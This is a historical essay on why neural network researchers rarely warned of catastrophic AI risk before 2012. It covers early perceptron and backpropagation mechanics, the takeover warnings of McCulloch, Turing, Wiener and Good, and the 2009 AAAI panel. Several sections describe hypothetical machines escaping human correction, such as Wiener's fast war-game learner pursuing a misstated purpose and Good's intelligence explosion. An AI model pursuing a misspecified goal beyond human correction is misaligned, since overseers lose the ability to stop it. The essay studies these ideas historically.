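# Why neural network researchers rarely discussed catastrophic risk before 2012

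## Neural networks to 2012 and what counts as silence about danger

A neural network is a system of simple connected units whose behaviour depends on adjustable connection strengths, usually learned from examples. These networks now underlie most of what people call artificial intelligence (AI), from image recognition to chatbots. The idea dates from 1943, and for most of the next seventy years its researchers were a minority within AI. From the 1960s until about 2012, they seldom said in public that their work might one day endanger humanity or escape human control. Explaining why requires a rough idea of what they were building and a fairly strict definition of a warning.

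### One artificial neuron

Each unit in a neural network is modelled loosely on a brain cell. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection) and adds up the products. If the total reaches a threshold, the unit outputs 1, and otherwise 0. The neuroscientist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed a neuron of this sort in 1943, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024).

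A neural network learns by changing its weights. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison Was a Woman* describes film from the mid-1960s in which a researcher trains the perceptron, a room-sized learning network, to tell men from women in photographs, using two switches labelled "man / woman" and "wrong / right". The machine classifies George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman because of his shaggy hair, and the researcher signals "wrong".

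A single neuron with invented numbers shows how such a correction works. The neuron has three inputs, each 1 if a feature is present in the photograph and 0 if it is absent. An output of 1 means "woman", and the threshold is 0.5.

| Feature | Harrison's photograph | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair over the ears | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Tie | 1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Moustache | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
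| Weighted total | | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Before training the total is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which is over the threshold, so the neuron outputs 1. The right answer was 0. The learning rule is:

new weight = old weight + step × (right answer − actual answer) × input

With a step of 0.2, each of the two weights whose input was 1 falls by 0.2. The moustache weight does not change, because its input was 0. For the same photograph, the neuron's total is now 0.3, which gives "man".

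One correction isn't enough. The neuron still gives a long-haired man without a tie a score of 0.7 and classifies him as a woman, and it now classifies a long-haired woman wearing a tie, whom it used to get right, as a man. Training therefore goes through many photographs many times. The full rule also adjusts the threshold. The real perceptron had no input for hair or ties. It had 400 light sensors wired at random to a middle layer of units, and training changed only the weights between that layer and the output.

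A single neuron cannot perform some tasks, whatever its weights. Suppose it should output 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is on. When both are off, the total is 0 and must fall below the threshold, so the threshold is above zero. When only one is on, its weight alone must reach the threshold. The two weights together are therefore at least twice the threshold, so the neuron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on. A network with a trainable middle layer, called a hidden layer, can solve this problem. But the simple learning rule needs a correct answer for each unit, and nobody knows the correct answer for a hidden unit.

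### From 1943 to 2012

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, devised the perceptron in 1957, and newspapers reported on it excitedly in 1958. *The perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) was more sober, offering a model of how the brain stores and organises information. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published an influential book on the limits of such machines, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences attributes a hiatus in funding to the book. Research continued at a lower level, some of it in Japan, where Shun-ichi Amari published on networks in 1972 and Kunihiko Fukushima described a many-layered pattern-recognition network in 1980.

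The revival came in the 1980s. John Hopfield, a physicist, showed in 1982 how a network could store memories and recover them from damaged versions, such as a misspelled word. Then in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated a way to train hidden layers, called backpropagation. It replaces the hard threshold with a smooth response, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. One then measures the average squared gap between the network's outputs and the right answers; call it D. Working backwards from the output, the method calculates for every weight how fast D would rise if that weight rose slightly. Each weight then moves a little way in the direction that lowers D:

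new weight = old weight − step × (rate of change of D with that weight)

Others had found the calculation earlier and used it on related problems. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams also showed that networks trained this way could do things that networks without a hidden layer provably could not, which the Academy considered more important.

The second decline, from the mid-1990s, is odd because it began just as networks were becoming useful. American banks began using networks developed by Yann LeCun and colleagues to read handwritten digits on cheques, and particle physicists adopted networks as a standard tool for sifting detector data. But networks with many densely connected layers remained very hard to train, and many in the field thought training them was infeasible. Machine learning researchers turned to other statistical methods. So networks mostly lost standing among those researchers,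 while banks and physics laboratories kept using the networks they had.

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a procedure that trained a deep network one layer at a time, after which backpropagation could fine-tune the whole network. This began the deep-learning revival, in which "deep" refers to the number of layers. Wide acceptance came six years later, through an annual contest based on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint) describes the network that won in 2012. It had 650,000 neurons and 60 million adjustable parameters, and was trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. On test images from the 2010 contest, the correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses 17% of the time, a considerably lower error rate than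 any earlier result.

That network, AlexNet, is why 2012 is the usual dividing line. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, credits it with having "kick-started today's prevailing approach to AI". The University of Toronto's *Neural network behind Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize to be preserved by Computer History Museum* goes further, claiming that very few machine learning researchers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all of them did afterwards. The university is describing its own achievement, and its "very few" leaves out the physicists and banks that also used networks. Still, the field's position did change. Before 2012, a network researcher who warned of danger would have been warning about a minority method with doubtful prospects.

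For insiders, 2012 is a less clear dividing line. Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* dates the turn in AI's fortunes to 2005, and anyone close to Hinton's group had seen several years of encouraging results before the contest. A statement from 2009 falls within the silent period, but its author may have had much better reasons for optimism than a colleague in 1999.

### Symbolic AI and reinforcement learning

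For most of this time, "AI" usually meant symbolic AI, the rival approach that dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s and programs machines to manipulate explicit symbols by rules. To recognise a handwritten 8, a symbolic programmer would write down what makes an 8 (two closed loops, one above the other) and then add rules for the ways people fail to close them. LeCun's team instead showed a network many examples. Connectionism is the view that intelligence, natural or artificial, is best explained and built with neural networks. Even in the late 1980s, with the revival of networks well under way, a newcomer could be taught only symbolic AI and told that networks were an inferior alternative, according to a recollection in a chapter from No Starch Press. A warning from an "AI pioneer" of those decades may therefore have nothing to do with network researchers.

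Reinforcement learning is harder to place. In it, a machine learns by trial and error to obtain as much of a numerical reward as possible, without being told the right action. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, insists that this differs from the error correction of the perceptron, and complains that even pioneers confused the two. The Harrison film shows how easily that happens. Smithsonian magazine describes the training as trial and error, but with only two possible answers, the signal "wrong" gives the right one away, so the machine was in effect learning from a supplied answer. By contrast, a machine learning to balance a pole on a moving cart receives a penalty when the pole falls, but no information about which push would have saved it.

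Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton turned reinforcement learning into a field, and the computing society ACM (2025) gave them its Turing Award for that work. The argument against counting Sutton as a neural network researcher is that reinforcement learning doesn't need networks. A program can store its estimates in a table instead, which is how the first part of his and Barto's textbook teaches the method.

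The case for counting reinforcement learning as neural network research rests on its origins. In the preface to the first edition of *Reinforcement Learning*, reprinted in Sutton and Barto (2018), they write that they first came to focus on reinforcement learning in late 1979, while working on one of the earliest projects to revive "networks of neuronlike adaptive elements". The project tested the physiologist Harry Klopf's idea that individual neurons are pleasure-seekers. It was based at a university centre for cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and communication in animals and machines from which early neural network research came. The link continued through the 1980s. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) titled their paper *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, and at the end of the decade Barto, Sutton and Watkins presented reinforcement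 learning to a neural network conference in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*.

That seems enough to include Sutton. Another reason to include him is that the same preface describes the founding idea as "a learning system that wants something", whereas a program that reads digits wants nothing in any sense that should worry anyone. If any part of the tradition was well placed to ask what a capable machine might do in pursuit of its own objective, it was Sutton's.

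### Four kinds of worry

People have different concerns about AI, and a remark about one is poor evidence of what the speaker thought about another. It therefore helps to sort the concerns into four kinds.

- **Takeover or extinction.** Takeover means machines gaining lasting power over human affairs against human wishes. Extinction is the end of the species as a result of what machines do.
- **Military and other misuse.** The machine does what its owner wants, and the owner wants to hurt someone. This was close to home for network researchers. The US Navy helped to pay for the perceptron, the CIA studied it in the early 1960s as a way to spot planes and ships in aerial photographs, and Air Force money supported Barto and Sutton's project.
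- **Unemployment and social harm.** Nobody has to intend any harm, and nothing has to break. A cheque reader that works perfectly can still cost clerks their jobs.
- **Ordinary malfunction.** The cheque reader takes a 7 for a 1, or the perceptron takes George Harrison for a woman. Somebody notices and puts it right.

Malfunction, misuse and takeover overlap. A network that misread an aerial photograph might help to start a war, which would be a malfunction with a catastrophic result. Catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of a civilisation or the whole species, is thus wider than takeover. Many takeover scenarios also begin as malfunctions, with a machine pursuing an objective that its builders specified badly. The useful test is whether people can still correct the machine afterwards. By that test, an engineer in 1990 who admitted that nobody could say how a trained network would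 treat an unfamiliar input was talking about malfunction, while a researcher who refused military money was taking a position on misuse. Neither had said anything about machines escaping human control, and the silence mainly concerns takeover and extinction.

### What silence means

In this history, "silence" means that network researchers rarely said in papers, books, lectures or interviews that their work might endanger humanity or escape control, though some did. We cannot tell from the printed record whether a researcher who never published on the subject had never thought of it, thought it silly, or privately worried about it a great deal.

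A short paper on digit recognition would not normally discuss the future of humanity, so the lack of a warning in a thousand such papers is very weak evidence. Textbook prefaces, closing chapters and interviews about the future of the field are better evidence, because researchers do use them to say where they think the work is going. Sutton and Barto mention in their 2018 preface that the final chapter "now includes" a discussion of the future impact of reinforcement learning on society, so the first edition, from 1998, evidently had none. That omission is stronger evidence, but still modest, since a technical introduction can leave out a great deal that its authors care about.

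Even a thorough search would miss some discussion of danger. Researchers did most of their talking in corridors and at conference dinners, and nobody wrote it down. Writing in languages other than English is also easy to miss. Seppo Linnainmaa set out the calculation behind backpropagation in a 1970 master's thesis in Finnish, Mikhail Tsetlin did early work on reward learning in the Soviet Union, and Japan had an active neural network community throughout the lean 1970s. Historians writing in English were slow to credit some of this technical work, even though other researchers had every reason to look for it. An essay expressing worry in a Russian or Japanese magazine would be far easier to overlook.

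Later recollections can fill some of the gaps, but some researchers did not live to give them. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, at 43. Those who gave interviews after 2012 knew what had happened since, which makes it hard to remember accurately what once seemed likely. Researchers across a whole field can also misremember its history. When Barto and Sutton turned to reinforcement learning in 1979, they shared the general impression that the early cyberneticists and AI researchers had already explored learning from reward thoroughly, but when they went back to the old papers, they found that hardly anyone had.

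## Early warnings from the founders of neural networks and cybernetics, 1948 to 1965

People talked publicly about machines taking control before the period when neural network researchers rarely discussed it, and some of them had helped start the field. On 22 September 1948 the Brooklyn Daily Eagle ran an article about Warren McCulloch, who co-invented the 1943 model neuron, under the headline "Warns Machines May Some Day Take Over The World". Afflictor's *Old Print Article* reproduces it. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good also raised the subject publicly over the next seventeen years. They did not all fear the same thing, and McCulloch ended up not sounding afraid.

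### McCulloch's robots

McCulloch's own words are a better guide than the headline, since newspapers write their own headlines. In the same month he spoke at the Hixon Symposium, a meeting on the brain in California. In the printed version, *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, he announced a revolution of "bigger and better robots" that "threatens us, the thinkers, with technological unemployment". He added that competition would compel people to foster the evolution of these machines. The newspaper may well have been reporting this talk, since the month and subject fit, but that is conjecture. Unemployment is a different worry from takeover, but the remark about competition comes closer to it, because it implies that people might be unable to stop developing the machines even if they wanted to.

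In the same talk, McCulloch gave a reason not to expect such robots soon. He estimated that the human brain has ten billion neurons. A vacuum tube worked about a thousand times as fast as a neuron, so ten million tubes could in principle match a brain. But they would need Niagara Falls to power them and the Niagara River to cool them. He concluded that the practical limit was about a thousandth of a brain.

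Four years later McCulloch asked how a machine might come to behave well, in a lecture printed as *Toward some circuitry of ethical robots* (1956). He imagined a machine that wants to play chess and, secondarily, to win. Nobody tells it the rules, but its opponent stops playing whenever it makes an illegal move. Because the machine wants to play, it gradually drops the moves that end games, and so works out the rules. McCulloch called this machine "ethical". He used "moral" for a machine with the rules programmed into it and "virtuous" for one wired so that it could make only legal moves. The ethical machine could learn any game its society played, but it could never be sure of the rules, and if its opponent cheated consistently, it would learn the cheating too.

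McCulloch did not offer this as a warning, but his model assumes that the opponent can walk away, which matters for takeover. A machine that could achieve its goals without a willing partner would have no reason to learn the partner's rules. McCulloch also limited the model to two players, noting that with three, any two can combine against the third.

By 1959 McCulloch was frightened of nuclear war. In *Where Is Fancy Bred?*, he retold the story of the Rabbi of Chelm, who made a clay robot, the Golem, to defend his people. The rabbi could not word his orders so that the Golem would not misunderstand them, and he eventually had to destroy it. McCulloch saw the same problem in computers that launch missiles. Retaliatory missiles had to launch before the attack arrived, and only push-button systems were fast enough, but an accident or sabotage could set them off. "It is too late for us to invent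 an ethical soul for the Golem," he concluded, which left only Armageddon or disarmament. McCulloch, a founder of neural networks, was warning of catastrophe, but the danger he described came from simple machines carrying out their orders.

In the film *The Living Machine* (1962), McCulloch says that machines might survive man and that they "would be standing on our shoulders", according to organism.earth's transcript. When the interviewer presses him on whether the world would then be missing anything important, he brings up the dinosaurs and remarks that man won't survive forever anyway. He evidently thought machines might succeed people, and did not treat this as something to prevent.

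### Turing's networks and his forecast

Turing described neural networks, which he called "unorganised machines", in a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He forecast that machines would take control three years later, in a separate document. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, judge that he was probably the first person to consider building computers from neuron-like units connected largely at random.

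Each unit takes its two inputs from units chosen at random. Every signal is 0 or 1, and at each tick of a central clock the unit calculates:

new output = 1 − (first input × second input)

Each unit in Turing's network outputs 0 only if both its inputs were 1. To make the network trainable, Turing added a small device with a switch to every connection. In one position the device inverts the signal, and in the other it sends a constant 1. The constant 1 in effect cuts the connection, because the unit then responds only to its other input. Training therefore means choosing which connections to cut, and Turing had no rule for choosing them. Training the later perceptron meant adjusting weights instead. Turing claimed that a large enough network could learn to do any job. Copeland and Proudfoot found this false for the machine as he defined it, but true if each connection has two of the devices.

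The report also describes a machine that learns from reward but isn't a neural network. When it has no instruction for a situation, it picks one at random and marks it as tentative. A "pleasure" signal makes all its tentative choices permanent, and a "pain" signal cancels them.

Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) was a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme. He was still thinking about how to train machines, and suggested giving the teacher two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. He thought that once machine thinking had started, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *Mocking AI Panic*, 2015). He concluded: "At some stage, therefore, we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Information Age).

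This forecast explicitly describes a takeover, and Turing had designed both neural networks and a machine that learned from reward. But the forecast concerns thinking machines of any kind and does not depend on neural networks. Turing did not sound as if he thought the matter urgent. *Mocking AI Panic* also quotes him calling the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and reports that he expected it, if it came at all, within the next thousand years.

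### Wiener on speed and badly stated purposes

Wiener, the MIT mathematician who gave cybernetics its name, did the most to work out how control might fail. His early public warnings were largely about jobs. In August 1950 the Brooklyn Daily Eagle reported, in an article that Afflictor reprints, that he expected Moscow and "mechanical brains" together to bring the United States a decade or more of ruin. But he had already set out the core of his later argument in an essay he drafted for the New York Times in 1949, which the paper never ran. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the essay as saying that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask".

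Wiener's full argument appeared in *Science* in May 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues that a machine can come up with strategies its maker did not foresee. This contradicted the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put in, from which people inferred that they could always step in and correct a machine. Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). It scored each possible move by adding up weighted features, such as pieces gained, much as a single artificial neuron does. It then went back over past games and changed the weights to fit the wins better. After 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could beat the people who had programmed them.

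His next point is about time. Wiener granted that people may be able, in principle, to understand any machine they build. They may not manage it soon enough, and for this the machine need not be cleverer than they are, only faster. He put the point in words, but it amounts to an inequality. People keep control only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

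An off switch shortens only the third of these times. Wiener compared the situation to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he can no longer sense where his limbs are, so he cannot stand. People with a working off switch may likewise not know when to use it until it is too late.

Wiener also warned that the purpose programmed into a machine might differ from what its owners want. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His more serious example was a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear war. Nobody can train it on real nuclear wars, so it must learn from war games. If the scoring in those games differs from what the country wants, the machine may choose a strategy that scores as a victory but destroys the country.

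High speed and a badly stated purpose are dangerous mainly in combination, because people can correct a slow machine before it does much harm, and a fast machine with the right purpose does what they want. Wiener concluded that when a machine is too fast to stop, its purpose had better be the one people really desire, "not merely a colorful imitation of it". His argument explains how an ordinary malfunction can become a loss of control, in the sense that people can no longer correct the machine, even if the machine has no superhuman intelligence or ill will.

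Wiener added a looser argument from slavery. He said that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but a slave cannot be completely both. He thought that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters, and that more capable machines would bring machine dominance nearer. This argument is weaker because a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would get any.

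In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview U.S. News & World Report published in February 1964, a few weeks before he died, Norbert Wiener doubted that machines would learn more than people "for a long time, if ever". He thought robots taking over the earth was science fiction unless people got into the habit of leaving every decision to the machine. But he repeated his earlier warning about war games almost unchanged.

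### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a famous checkers program that learned from its own play, replied in Science in September 1960. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer supplied.

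As an answer to the slavery argument, this is quite good. A checkers program does not resent its programmer.

Samuel's point that a machine is not a genie and has no will does not answer Wiener's argument about speed and purpose. The bottle factory has no will either. Its owner asked for maximum output, and the subsidiary intentions (order more glass, run a night shift) follow correctly from that. The more faithfully a machine carries out its instructions, the more it matters that the instructions were right. Wiener and Samuel agreed that the machine pursues what people have specified. They needed to argue about whether people can specify what they want well enough, and whether they can intervene in time if they can't.

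A better reply to Wiener would have been that people can refuse to connect fast machines to anything irreversible. He might not have objected, since he told U.S. News & World Report that nobody who makes a new weapon has to use it immediately.

Samuel didn't change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, described Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged the fears "largely unjustified" because computers had done so much good. But he also noted that the automatic factory Wiener had envisioned was "still not fully realized". Since nobody had yet built the machines in question, twenty-one years without a disaster is weak evidence about their dangers.

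### Good's intelligence explosion

Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, drafted *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) in 1963. In a much-quoted argument, reprinted in a book extract on Bookmate, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

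"Unquestionably" is too strong, because every machine could design a better one without causing an explosion. If the first machine has an ability of 100, in arbitrary units, and its successors add 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, ability never passes 200. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink too quickly from one machine to the next, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't guarantee that.

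Good mentioned control only as a condition. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Although he recognized this danger, he still wanted the machine built soon, and claimed in his opening sentence that human survival depends on building one early.

Good also believed that the first ultraintelligent machine was "most likely to incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry". He thought that a theory of the brain would partly explain the machine's behaviour. He adapted that theory from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that groups of brain cells that are repeatedly active together become linked and act as a unit. Good's prediction left room for other components and covered only the first machine. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones,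 and he declined to guess on what principles. Even so, no other warning of the period ties machines beyond human control so directly to neural networks.

### Why the next generation did not take up the subject

By 1965, a young network researcher could have read the case for worry in Science or in *Advances in Computers*, the series that published Good, so simple ignorance of the idea probably does not explain why the field rarely discussed it. Popular magazines covered the subject too. Time's *The Thinking Machine* asked whether the computer would be "Ruler or Tool?" and reported McCulloch's sardonic suggestion that human brains had been shrinking since the Stone Age, perhaps because individuals needed them less in a more elaborate society. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, written for Fortune, discussed the fear of machines alongside the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein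 and the androids of science-fiction magazines. This association with fiction may have made the idea harder for scientists to take seriously, though this is conjecture.

Among the reasons neural network researchers rarely discussed catastrophic risk, the deaths of early founders are the easiest to document. Turing died in 1954, Wiener in 1964 and McCulloch in 1969, according to *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* (Husbands and Holland, 2012). It is unclear how much these deaths mattered, because Good lived until 2009 and his presence did not lead network researchers to discuss machine takeover more.

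There is documented evidence that Turing's work did not reach later neural network researchers, though it mostly concerns his technical work. His 1948 report was not published until 1968. Copeland and Proudfoot concluded that Rosenblatt seems not to have heard of Turing's networks. They also found no sign that Rumelhart and his colleagues knew of the networks when they wrote their histories in 1986. Turing's 1951 talk was also hard to find, and a journal printed it after his death in a series for documents "not otherwise readily available". Network researchers therefore probably did not get the forecast from Turing's text, but they could have met the same idea elsewhere.

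There was no such break with McCulloch. He attended the 1958 symposium near London at which Rosenblatt presented the perceptron. Seymour Papert, who later wrote the book with Marvin Minsky on the limits of perceptrons, introduced McCulloch's collected essays. In *Introduction to Embodiments of Mind by Warren S. McCulloch* (Daily Papert), Papert praises the 1943 neuron paper as a route to machines that could embody any theory of mind meeting some very general conditions. The next generation knew McCulloch and his theory, but it is unknown whether he ever talked to them about the Golem.

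The decline of cybernetics is a more interesting possible explanation. The field brought together an unusually wide mix of professions. The Ratio Club, a British dining club where McCulloch gave the opening talk in 1949, included psychiatrists, engineers, physiologists and mathematicians such as Turing. In such company, people could discuss both circuits and the fate of society without seeming to leave their subject. The argument is that once cybernetics broke up into specialities, considering the fate of society was no longer anyone's job. This is plausible but remains conjecture.

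McCulloch reported in *Where Is Fancy Bred?* that cybernetics was "still a dirty word" in English medicine, and that a French newspaper had warned its readers that he looked like Father Christmas but was really the devil. The British steel industry, though, found cybernetics profitable. Such dislike alone did not keep the founders quiet, since McCulloch told the Golem story in the same talk and Wiener's article in Science came out the following year.

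The other possible explanation is that the ambition to build a general intelligence shifted to symbolic AI, and the worry shifted with it. At least one good piece of evidence supports this. In Scientific American in September 1966, Minsky, by then a leader of symbolic AI, predicted "a rapid evolutionary process" once programs could really improve themselves, and raised the question of whether people could keep control of the machines. So the theme did pass to a younger researcher in symbolic AI. But it is conjecture that network researchers fell silent because the people with the largest ambitions had gone elsewhere.

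Not everyone in computing agreed with Minsky. U.S. News & World Report also asked Robert Fano, who ran MIT's large computer project, about the danger. He compared a computer to a knife, which is harmful only in irresponsible hands. His comparison addressed misuse but not the possibility of computers taking over.

Decades later, a contributor to LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, came across Wiener's article. The resulting post, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, notes a "strong overlap" with the forum's own discussions. One reader's surprise is slight evidence that some people who later made the argument had worked it out without knowing that Wiener already had.

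## What papers, textbooks and leading researchers said about danger before 2012

After the mid-1960s, few people who built neural networks repeated the founders' warnings. It is hard to establish how few, because there is no record of what people didn't say. A study of conference papers comes closest to measuring it. There is better but more limited evidence from a textbook, a 2009 panel of eminent AI researchers, and the public statements of Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Sutton.

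### Influential papers

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied what machine learning researchers value by reading 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. Roughly half the papers came from 2008 and 2009 and the rest from 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and scored it for possible harms: 0 for no mention of harm, 1 for a harm mentioned but not discussed, and 2 for a harm discussed. Any kind of harm counted, including biased predictions and surveillance, so a paper could score above 0 much more easily than if only warnings of catastrophe had counted. They gave each paper a second score for whether it connected its work with any need of society and how well it justified the connection.

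The older group has 47 papers, two of which actually date from 2010. All 47 scored 0 for harm.

| Papers from | Number | Mention any possible harm | Mention any need of society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 47 | 0 | 12 |
| 2018–2019 | 53 | 2 | 16 |

None of the 47 papers mentioned danger, but this is weaker evidence of silence than it seems, because 35 of them did not mention any benefit to society either. Researchers who did not explain how a faster way to factorise a matrix might help people outside the field were unlikely to discuss how it might harm them.

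The later papers are another reason for doubt. By 2018 neural networks dominated AI and several well-known people had publicly warned about it, yet only two papers out of 53 mentioned any harm. One introduced a set of tests for language systems and the other dealt with machine-written fake news. Suppose each older paper had had the same 2-in-53 chance of mentioning a harm. The chance that none of them would do so is:

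(1 − 2/53)^47 ≈ 0.16

That is about one in six, so the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The measure mostly shows what people put in conference papers. If it hardly moved while public discussion of AI changed so much, we can't learn much from it about how worried researchers were in either period.

The 12 older papers that did mention a need of society are more informative, though few, because a sentence about danger would have looked least out of place in them. They still mentioned only the good their work might do. One, about analysing data without exposing the people in it, got credit for the need it served and scored 0 for harm, like the rest.

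Only about 12 of the 47 older papers concern neural networks, judging by their titles. Hinton co-wrote three of them, and Yoshua Bengio, another leader of the deep-learning revival, co-wrote three more. Another three came from Andrew Ng's group at Stanford, including one on training large deep networks with graphics processors. Birhane and colleagues chose papers by the citations they had collected years later, so the selection favored work that proved influential. Even these papers did not mention a harm.

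The other 35 or so papers covered rival statistical methods, which were more fashionable at the time, and they did not mention harm either. Whatever kept harm out of conference papers therefore also affected researchers using more popular methods. Commercial discretion does not explain the omission either. In 2008 and 2009, 45% of the papers had a corporate author or corporate funding, but the other 55% also did not mention harm.

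### Textbooks

The best textbook comparison available is between the 1998 and 2018 editions of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*. Judging by the 2018 preface, only the later edition discusses reinforcement learning's future impact on society.

The central idea of learning from reward did not change between the editions, so Norbert Wiener's worry about badly stated purposes applied to the methods of 1998 as much as to those of 2018. By 2018, the methods worked better and more people were talking about the consequences. That suggests the authors left the subject out in 1998 because it did not seem pressing or did not seem to belong in a technical introduction, though the preface alone is not enough to tell which.

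One book is weak evidence for a claim about textbooks in general. The obvious books to compare are the two *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes of 1986, which did much to spread the revival of neural networks, and Christopher Bishop's 1995 textbook, *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition*. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's general AI textbook, also from 1995, would offer a contrast from outside neural network research. None of these works have been checked for discussion of danger, so they can't yet be used as evidence of whether textbooks discussed it.

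### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society of AI researchers. He set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. According to AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, its brief was to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures" and to consider whether the field needed guidelines for research. The panel's conclusions are better evidence of professional opinion than conference papers are, because prominent researchers were asked about danger directly, which was rare.

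AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including the two chairs. Nineteen of them appear in a group photograph taken at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, on 21 and 22 February 2009. The panel included at least one active neural network researcher, Ng, who attended in the same year that his group published its three influential papers on deep networks. Hinton, Bengio, Yann LeCun and Sutton, the people now most closely associated with neural networks and reinforcement learning, were not members. Their absence may not be significant, and it is unknown whether Horvitz invited any of them.

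The panel met at Asilomar, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA (spliced genetic material) during a moratorium on the research. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, welcomed the association with scientific responsibility but thought the circumstances very different. The biologists had faced sudden new powers that needed urgent attention, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

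One of the panel's three groups, on "pace, concerns, control", considered the possibility of catastrophe and reviewed earlier writing on I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about such an explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group recommended telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

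The chairs' interim report does not spell out those reasons. It gives no probability for the outcomes and no period over which they were supposed to be unlikely. Its closest thing to an argument is the remark about disappointing progress, but slow progress is only a reason to expect human-level AI later, and doesn't show that people could control such a machine once they had it.

In the report, Horvitz and Selman also attributed the worry to people outside the field, such as lay people, futurists and science-fiction writers. They mentioned Ray Kurzweil, a popular writer on the coming "singularity", and Isaac Asimov, who wrote stories about robots, but not Wiener, Turing or Good. The members may well have discussed Good when they reviewed the earlier writing, but a reader of the report would not learn that Good, a colleague of Turing's, had raised the possibility in a scientific series 44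 years earlier.

The panel's members still agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, "to minimize unexpected outcomes". Some also wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion properly and find out how likely each version of it was, which would be sensible to do before telling the public that the likelihood is low.

The other two groups covered misuse and social harm, and the panel sounded more concerned about these. Members expected that criminals or hostile governments might one day build malicious software that learned about its victims over a long period before acting. They knew of no such case, but recommended starting work on defences before one occurred. They also discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system made a costly mistake, the use of such systems to choose targets for weapons, and machines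 that appear to care about people but feel nothing. These researchers were willing to talk about harm in public, and takeover was the only kind of danger they thought the public worried about too much.

Six of the panel's members presented its deliberations at the Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena on 15 July 2009, according to the conference programme. Ten days later the New York Times ran the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". As with Warren McCulloch in 1948, the headline did not reflect the scientists' opinion well. According to the panel's interim report, published the following month, the scientists were mostly not worried about machines outsmarting people.

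In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the panel saw no great urgency and that warnings of risk "came from outside AI" and seemed too alarmist. By the time he made the slides, he thought a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear. He recalled that the self-driving car Stanley had driven "blind" in 2005. Sebastian Thrun, who led the team that built Stanley, had been on the panel.

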